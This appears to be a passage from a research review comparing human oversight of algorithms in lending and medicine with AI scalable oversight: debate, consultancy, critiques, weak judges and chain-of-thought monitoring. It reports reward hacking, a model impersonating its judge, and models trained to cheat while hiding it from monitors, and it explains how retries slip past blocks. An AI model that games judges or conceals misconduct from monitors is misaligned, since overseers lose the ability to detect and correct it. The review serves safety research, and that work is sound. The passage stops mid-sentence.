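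In a starker example from medicine, physicians gained little from a model that had the same information they did. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians were free to reject its suggestions, and on these cases that freedom apparently kept them from getting most of the benefit. Models have improved greatly since then, so physicians who know nothing about a case beyond what the model knows now have even more reason to defer.

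In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) separately tested the effects of showing radiologists an AI's predictions and background information about the patient that the AI lacked. The background information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same scan. Because a radiologist and an AI can misread the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent opinions.

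People without professional training can also intervene in the wrong cases. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment in which 292 people could base a prediction either on an algorithm's recommendation or on an equally accurate person's. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and were seven percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, so the option to adjust made the final predictions less accurate.

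Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations could still be worthwhile if they would otherwise refuse to use a good algorithm. Sele and Chugunova add that whether it is worthwhile probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is, and whether she can understand the information behind the recommendation. Online volunteers do not represent credit officers well in at least one of these respects.

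Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. The study tested this on 181 recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Yang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that recruiters screened less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. This is an experimental version of Bainbridge's irony of automation. A bank therefore cannot assume that officers who caught errors in last year's software will catch them in this year's better version.

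People may make better decisions if they form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in imaginary criminal cases, with help from a supposed AI that was sometimes wrong. Its mistakes did more harm to the judgements of people who saw its answer first. But Yang's bankers formed a view first and still gained nothing from the final say, so asking for an independent judgement doesn't help when the person has nothing new to contribute.

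### When the person shares the bias

European law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. To test whether it does, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

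The researchers first had 528 members of the public do as many sums as they could in five minutes, and decide how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. Each professional's pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen workers completed, or how much one of their chosen borrowers returned.

Some of the professionals decided alone. Others received recommendations from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they were using and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade.

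People followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, and people who preferred a certain kind of applicant overrode its recommendations partly to choose that kind.

They also often ignored good advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and so earned no more than people who had no AI. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

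The overseers may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, and the overseers were paid for performance. In follow-up interviews, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. If that explains the result, they had the power and the information to prevent discrimination but lacked what Sterz, Baum and colleagues call fitting intentions, and a clearer explanation would not have changed their priorities.

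The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Both requests seem reasonable. If a loan officer approves applicants the AI would have rejected and never learns whether they repaid their loans, she can't tell which of those overrides were mistakes.

### Explanations for the person who decides

An explanation should help an officer choose which decisions to overrule. If the stated reason for refusing a woman is an unpaid debt, and her file contains proof that she paid it, the officer can see the mistake at once.

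The most encouraging evidence again comes from lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Tian Lu and co-authors had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, by an amount that depended on the conditions.

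In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was very accurate and that the gains came from correcting a small number of its mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' disagreements with it better targeted, but not much more frequent. Evaluators were most likely to be right when those reasons seemed to contradict one another. Those who disagreed too often made decisions worse. The main benefit was that evaluators approved good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without approving many more bad ones.

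In the terms of the loan example, the explanations seem to have raised the catch rate without raising the false-alarm rate much.

Explanations alone may not be enough, however. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report an experiment at a large Asian microloan company. People did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only its explanations or only extensive information about the applicant. When they had both, the default rate fell below the machine's own. Unexpected explanations apparently prompted people to re-examine details they had overlooked, some of which revealed the machine's mistakes. The gap between how they treated men and women also shrank. The two lending papers have very similar designs and acknowledge the same research grant, so counting them as independent confirmations would be unwise.

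Persuasive explanations can make people agree with an AI more often without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject, and some also saw its written reasons. Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to reach the AI's conclusion, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI help made better choices than those who worked alone. But screeners who saw the reasons agreed with the AI more often than those who saw only its recommendation, and their choices were no better.

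A fluent explanation can therefore lead people to agree with the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. Screeners who were working quickly had little chance to check the AI's reasons, and may have assumed it was right because it gave reasons at all. This would be especially risky for a loan officer with 200 refusals to sign in a day.

An older medical study tested explanations of faulty models. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing problems, along with chest X-rays and, in some cases, an AI's predictions. Without the AI, clinicians got 73% of diagnoses right. An ordinary AI's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with images highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

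The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. Clinicians may not have known how to read such images, and a plain statement that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better.

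Practice doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people were given an explanation of how an algorithm worked and used the algorithm over several rounds, but still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations. The article argues that the law should require organisations to test human oversight, which would at least reveal when an explanation has failed to help.

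Explanations seem to help when the reader can check them against something else. Lu's evaluators could compare the algorithm's reasons with a detailed application, while Lane's screeners had only a short time with each proposal. The biased medical models don't fit this pattern well, because the clinicians had plenty of other information about the patients. The Joint Research Centre's experiment doesn't fit well either, because the explanation showed the fault and people went along with it anyway.

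### Did the person know something the model did not?

These studies suggest that the final say helps when the person holding it has relevant information that the model lacks. The table compares this rule with the experiments in which people decided after seeing a model's output. Some studies don't report exactly what information the person and the model each had, so some entries in the middle column are inferences.

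| Study | Did the person know something extra? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, obscure private firms | Probably, from dealing with them | Fewer late payments |
| Costello and colleagues, firms with more public information | Probably less | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, from interviews | Small average gain, larger when officers noted such information |
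| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes, when shown the patient's background | Background information helped, AI predictions did not |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No significant change in accuracy |
| Goh and colleagues | No | Scored far below the model alone |
| Sele and Chugunova | Probably not | Less accurate when they could adjust |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No | Earned no more than people without AI |
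| Lane and colleagues | Probably not | Written reasons raised agreement but not quality |
| *The Power of Disagreement* | Unclear | Did better than people or algorithm alone |
| *1 + 1 > 2?* | Unclear | Fewer defaults, but only with rich information and explanations |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Probably, from the patient's history and tests | Biased AI still made diagnoses worse |

The car-loan experiment can't test the rule because nobody in it overruled a machine. The experiments by Agudo and Dell'Acqua, and the one in The Parliament Magazine, mostly test whether people notice a machine's mistakes, which is a separate condition for a good override.

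Most of the other results are consistent with this. The clearest support comes from Costello's study of lenders, in which the same people using the same slider did better with some borrowers than with others. Differences in skill between lenders can't easily explain that, but the borrower groups were chosen after the fact, so the result could still be due to chance.

Lu's two experiments suggest that the rule is too narrow. The evaluators succeeded partly by noticing that the algorithm's reasons were incoherent, and they may not have needed any fact that the algorithm lacked. A person can apparently help by spotting a bad inference as well as by supplying a missing fact. But spotting bad inferences is less reliable, since participants in several other experiments saw a machine's reasons and failed to do so.

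The main evidence that extra knowledge is not enough comes from Jabbour's study. The clinicians had the patient's history and test results, but a biased AI still misled many of them. The final say protects a patient only if the doctor trusts her own knowledge over the AI's prediction in the right cases.

The practical lesson for a bank is to let officers overrule the software mainly when they can write down what it missed. This rule would help the woman with the repaid debt, because a bank statement showing the repayment should settle the matter. An officer who merely felt that the software was too harsh would have to let the refusal stand. The rule would prevent some correct overrides based on instinct but, judging by Yang's bankers, at least as many mistaken ones. California's law on automated dismissals also requires outside evidence, but for upholding the system's output rather than overruling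 it.

A written reason won't always reveal why an officer overruled the software. In Chen's data, officers added value when an existing client or an acquaintance had recommended the borrower, but reduced it when the borrower came from their own home town. Either kind of connection could give an officer private knowledge of the borrower, and could also make her want to approve the loan. The bank can learn which kind improves decisions only by tracking which loans are repaid.

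## Scalable oversight proposals: what the human verdict decides

A loan officer can improve on good software when she has a bank statement that the software lacked. People who oversee the most capable AI systems may have no such advantage. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. The overseer may not be able to tell a sound proof from a subtly broken one, and she can't check every answer.

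Most proposals therefore use AI to help the person judge. In an early test by Bowman's team, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

The proposals differ in how they use the human judge's verdict. Developers usually use it as a training signal to make the system more likely to produce the kind of answer the judge approved. The verdict can also determine whether a particular answer is released, much as a veto would stop a bank's refusal letter. Or it can be a report with no automatic consequence, like an audit or a non-binding finding.

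A training signal has no exact counterpart in the loan example. The closest would be an audit that automatically retrained the bank's software, with nobody at the bank able to refuse the retraining. Like any audit, it would come too late to help the woman with the repaid debt.

### Debate, critiques and reward models

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The winner earns a reward, and training makes both systems better at winning.

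In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport, but the debaters have a reason to bring it up.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and training should produce honest systems.

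Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem whose solution is quick to check (the class NP). If two perfect debaters help her, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and is thought to be far larger. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. If her total is wrong, her count for either the lower or the upper half of the range must be wrong, and the other debater, Bob, says which. After about 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

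Real arguments may not divide so neatly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A debater defending a wrong answer can build a long, complicated argument that the honest debater can't rebut concisely. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge which step fails.

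In this scheme, a person judges only some of the debates, and only during training. A second model, trained to predict human verdicts, can judge the rest. Once the system is in use, it can answer without a debate or a judge. The verdicts given during training do not correct a wrong answer that a user later receives.

AI-written critiques are simpler. One model answers, a model criticises the answer, and a person reads both before rating the answer. The critique only informs the rating, which developers can then train on. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarise earlier findings that critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invent problems. Critiques can therefore raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but they are also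 better critics.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds more stages. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and its predictions serve as feedback for training another AI system. That system can help people rate the outputs of a more capable one, and those ratings train the next reward model. At each stage, people judge a sample of outputs and the reward model extends their verdicts to the rest. A mistake that people make consistently at an early stage can therefore spread to later ones.

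Training can make these verdicts strongly shape a model's behavior. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. In one version, they instructed the model to give wrong answers, and at first it did. But correct answers earned more approval from the judge, and later in training the model ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model that never received it. The paper describes this as a fairly mild test, since a harmful tendency learned in training could be harder to remove than an instruction.

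The same incentive can work against what developers want. In one version of the debate, they instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the judge rejected them, and the critic learned to attack nearly everything.

### One adviser with something to gain

In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer while a judge questions it and then decides. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a comparison for debate, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful.

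Consultancy resembles explanation-only review in which the explainer has a stake in the outcome. The bank that refused the woman a loan also chooses which facts to tell her and wants her to accept them. But she can't change the decision, whereas the judge in a consultancy has the final say on the answer. The experiments therefore test whether an interested party's explanation helps someone find the truth when that person has full authority to decide.

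The first experiments used questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The debaters and consultants had the full text and could show the judges verified quotations. Michael and colleagues recruited people for every role, including members of a university debating team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters and consultants.

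| Experiment | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Not listed | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Khan's experiment, judges did better with an explanation from an interested consultant than with none, and better still when an opponent was added. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues made the consultants more persuasive, but more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Michael's team found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either.

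However, quotations from a hidden story are a large advantage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems in which the AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but on the tasks without hidden information it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When the consultant could choose its own side, the judge found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Training on such verdicts would reward the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers.

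These three experiments measured how well people and models judge. They did not use the verdicts to train the AI debaters, so they can't show what the debaters would learn from winning.

### Newer results with people and AI judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. They were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

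The most recent human results are less impressive than those from 2024. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports on 507 people who judged statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy after consultancy was close to 50%.

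Guessing would also have scored 50%. The debate group started below that, so making people doubt their first answer could by itself account for about half of the gain. More than two in five were still wrong after the debate, which would make them a poor gate. Groups that voted after the debate, giving more weight to confident members' votes, reached 65%. Only about a quarter of individual judges across the debate and group conditions rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but those who did were right three-quarters of the time.

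Results were mixed for weaker AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. A developer who replaced human judges with a small model to save money could get a worse training signal than if the model had judged without the debate.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, comparing consultancy with a version of debate in which a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three pairs the critic helped, mostly because the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic had said without checking it. Rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added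 nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could easily test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what it says.

Weak judges may also do better if the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that a collaborative method of settling disagreements between two advisers beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The weakest judges benefited most, while debate worked better for stronger ones.

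### Training on a weak judge's approval

A judge's accuracy matters less in training than whether the system can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge makes random mistakes 30% of the time. It still approves 70% of correct answers and only 30% of wrong ones, so training favours correct answers. But if the judge always approves any answer that includes a claim of verification, even a wrong one, the system will learn to add that claim, even if it rarely did so at first. Researchers call this reward hacking.

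In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, when the model had no critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. The model learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

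With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed high as training continued. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Weakening the judge made it easier to exploit, but letting the model answer the critic recovered much of the loss.

The critics also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote at great length and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

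In a training run, as in content moderation, credit and medicine, a sound finding does little if nobody acts on it. The critic learned to recognise faulty solutions accurately when the researchers trained it directly on correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. A better critique doesn't change the training signal unless it changes the verdict. But letting every verdict take effect is dangerous when the judge is easy to fool, as the model trained without a critic shows.

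### How the odds change as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how oversight fares as the overseen system pulls ahead. They borrow the Elo ratings that chess players use. An overseer, which they call the Guard, plays against a system that tries to defeat it, the Houdini. Each has a rating for the game in question, and the Guard's chance of winning is:

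1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

Each model also has a general ability rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The paper assumes that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model masters the game. The line can be steeper for one role than the other. If attackers gain more from extra ability than overseers do, oversight gets harder as both improve.

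A developer might narrow the gap by working in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose a game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the advantage disappears and the Guard wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. A second intermediate model lowers the overall success rate to 56%, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

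Engels and colleagues fitted their model to four games and estimated the success rate against a system 400 points more able, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
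| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking at random, though it is much higher than the others' results.

These are projections from simple games in which the models cheated because they were told to. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were better hidden. The calculation also assumes that if the overseer wins at one step, the next model is trustworthy. For that to hold, the overseer's verdict would have to change or block that model, since an ignored warning would leave an untrustworthy model overseeing the next step.

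### A gate with known error rates

A verdict can also decide whether to accept a single answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) works out when a person could do this reliably without being able to produce the answer herself. Like consultancy, the method has one AI and one human judge, but the judge counts only the checks that the AI's claim passes as evidence, not how eloquently the AI argues. She accepts the claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if it fails a check or she runs out of rounds.

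The result depends on three numbers. A false claim passes a properly executed check with probability at most q. The reviewer executes a check properly with probability at least c. An honest AI supplies what she needs with probability at least a. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a check that she gets wrong. If the numbers are the same for every check, then after n checks:

Chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c × (1 − q))ⁿ

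Chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

Suppose an AI has multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers). The reviewer can test the result by multiplying each side of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the answers. If the AI's product is wrong, each test exposes the error at least half the time, so q is 0.5. In the paper's example, a is 0.99 and c is about 0.99. The reviewer wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

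| Number of checks | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 89.4% |

Only five checks meet both targets. Multiplying the matrices directly would miss the first target, because the paper assumes that the reviewer would make a mistake about 6% of the time. But nobody measured that figure, and if the direct method were half as demanding as the paper assumes, it would also meet both targets. Nobody yet knows whether people check more reliably in small pieces.

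Many tasks have no test as powerful as this one. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random has only a 1% chance of landing on the broken one. If the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule would have to pass 332 random checks to reduce the chance of a false acceptance to 5%. The guaranteed minimum chance that she accepts a faultless schedule would then be practically zero. She would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

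A gate without such checks can fail badly on hard questions. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6 and used its own judgement to decide whether to accept its answers. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong first answers unchanged and 67% of the correct ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the correct ones, so its approval there was not evidence that an answer was right.

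### Where the comparison with banks and hospitals fails

A mistaken veto often does less harm when an AI has produced the answer. The five matrix checks could reject up to 9% of correct products. If 95% of the products were correct, the checks could reject more correct ones than wrong ones, as the loan reviewer's overrides did. But the reviewer can easily ask for the calculation again, whereas a patient who misses an urgent drug may be harmed before anyone reconsiders. This advantage is smaller when the output is an action, as it is for AI agents.

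Developers can also repeat the judging. Khan's team showed AI judges each debate twice, reversing the order of the debaters the second time, and the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts on every solution. A loan officer can't read the same file eight times as if it were new. Repetition reduces random errors but not errors that the verdicts share. Carro and colleagues found that enlarging a panel from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. Discussion among seven judges helped when they were different models, but not when they were copies of one model.

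In training, uptake is also automatic, whereas it differed between TikTok and Meta and between Equifax and Experian. The evidence from platforms and credit bureaus is therefore a poor guide to whether verdicts will have an effect in training, though it still applies to reports that a developer is free to ignore.

Persuasion is a more serious difference. A system trained on a judge's approval has been rewarded for whatever won that approval, whereas the bank's software does not try to persuade the officer who reviews it. The model in the 2026 experiment impersonated the judge without being told to. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can similarly push it to hide things. The experiment may understate the danger to human judges. Its judge and model had similar designs and training, but a system far more capable than people might mislead them in ways that neither they nor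 a weaker model would think to look for.

A bank also eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling only because their mathematics problems had known answers. Scalable oversight is most needed for work without known answers, such as open-ended research. A developer training a system on such work would see the judge's approval rise but could not tell from that alone whether the system was getting better at the research or at pleasing the judge.

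## Does acting on a monitor's findings make the findings less reliable?

If a developer can't tell whether a model is getting better at research or at pleasing its judge, they need evidence that was not itself rewarded in training. One possible source is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning and flag signs of cheating. But if the developer penalises the model for what the monitor flags, the model may learn to keep cheating but leave the signs out of its reasoning.

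The strongest AI-specific argument for explanation-only oversight is that a reviewer whose verdicts count towards a model's reward may make the evidence she relies on useless, because those verdicts change the model. A loan officer who overrules a refusal does not change the bank's software.

### Why written reasoning is worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gives two reasons why reading a model's written reasoning may reveal misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down, because nearly all leading models have a design that needs the text as working memory to carry out a long series of dependent steps. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to. The second reason is less dependable, because this habit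 can change.

Developers usually reward a model's final answer and ignore the reasoning that led to it, so the reasoning can contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer. For example, models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But a model may still leave out the part that matters, and Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning only as an addition to other safety methods.

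### A penalty in training and a block in use

Suppose a model is learning to program and earns one point when its program passes automatic tests. Honest attempts at hard tasks pass 30% of the time, while a shortcut that fools the tests always passes. The developer adds a monitor that deducts 0.8 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt now earns 0.3 points on average, a shortcut earns 0.2 points if the reasoning mentions it, and a shortcut the reasoning doesn't mention still earns the full point.

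Under the penalty, the model therefore scores higher for honest work than for open cheating, but highest for cheating that its reasoning doesn't mention. As with other reward hacking, this behaviour can develop without any plan to deceive, as long as the model occasionally happens to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning.

The penalty would do much less harm if the tests could not be gamed, because honest work would then score highest. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* similarly splits the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning text, and predicts damage when the two conflict.

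When a monitor blocks an answer or action during use, it puts no direct training pressure on the model. The model stays the same, so its next chain of thought is as informative as the last.

Blocking can still select for what the monitor misses. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful actions and the system tries again after each block, a harmful action has a 92% chance of getting through within five tries, assuming the misses are independent. Findings can also affect training indirectly. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks may, over several training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less. A company that trained its next model only on conversations the monitor had passed would create similar pressure.

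### What happened when developers penalised reasoning

As *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* recounts, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in March 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can produce misbehaviour the monitor can't detect. They therefore proposed training only against monitors that see the model's outputs but not its reasoning.

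In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor, and picked out a version that hid its cheating well. It cheated on 86% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Because they chose this version for its concealment, the figures describe a severe case and don't indicate how much reliability a monitor typically loses.

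*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a milder case at Google, in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the 61% fall was in how often cheating-related terms appeared in its reasoning. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Cheating-related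 terms fell by much more than that, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

A monitor that relied only on such mentions could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. A developer who saw only that mentions were falling would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall, though this evidence comes from only one run and one comparison.

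### When the damage did not appear

OpenAI has also accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect behaviour from the reasoning. The company still aims to avoid grading reasoning because it expects that enough grading pressure would eventually damage monitorability.

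Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, largely agreed. AI graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly steady during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the same monitorability score.

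These results make a large effect unlikely, but they could miss a narrow one. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average reward and monitorability score barely changed. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. Such a model's reasoning might still reveal the goal when it tried to do something harmful, but the developer would have lost an early warning and might not know to look for one.

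Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible. Google's penalty targeted the shortcuts that the model was writing about, whereas the reasoning that OpenAI's graders could see apparently had very little influence on them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader also scored only 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI's finding that accidental exposure did little damage is therefore weak evidence about the effects of deliberately penalizing a model for confessing to misconduct.

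Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not remove all of the risk either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that penalising outputs alone can still make reasoning less informative. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Harmless-looking reasoning also tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, so rewarding those answers reinforces the reasoning that preceded them. The paper proposes two remedies that reduce the problem.

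### Rewarding reasoning that gives more away

Some training on reasoning makes a monitor's job easier. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* proposes rewarding a model when the monitor judges it accurately. A model that cheats and admits it in its reasoning would earn the reward because the admission helps the monitor, whereas under a penalty it would lose points for the same admission. However, the developer needs to know the right verdict in each training case. Anwar and colleagues also report that earlier attempts at such training brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

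Their own method needs no monitor. For each problem, the model produces several chains of thought, each with its own answer. The reward for one chain of thought is:

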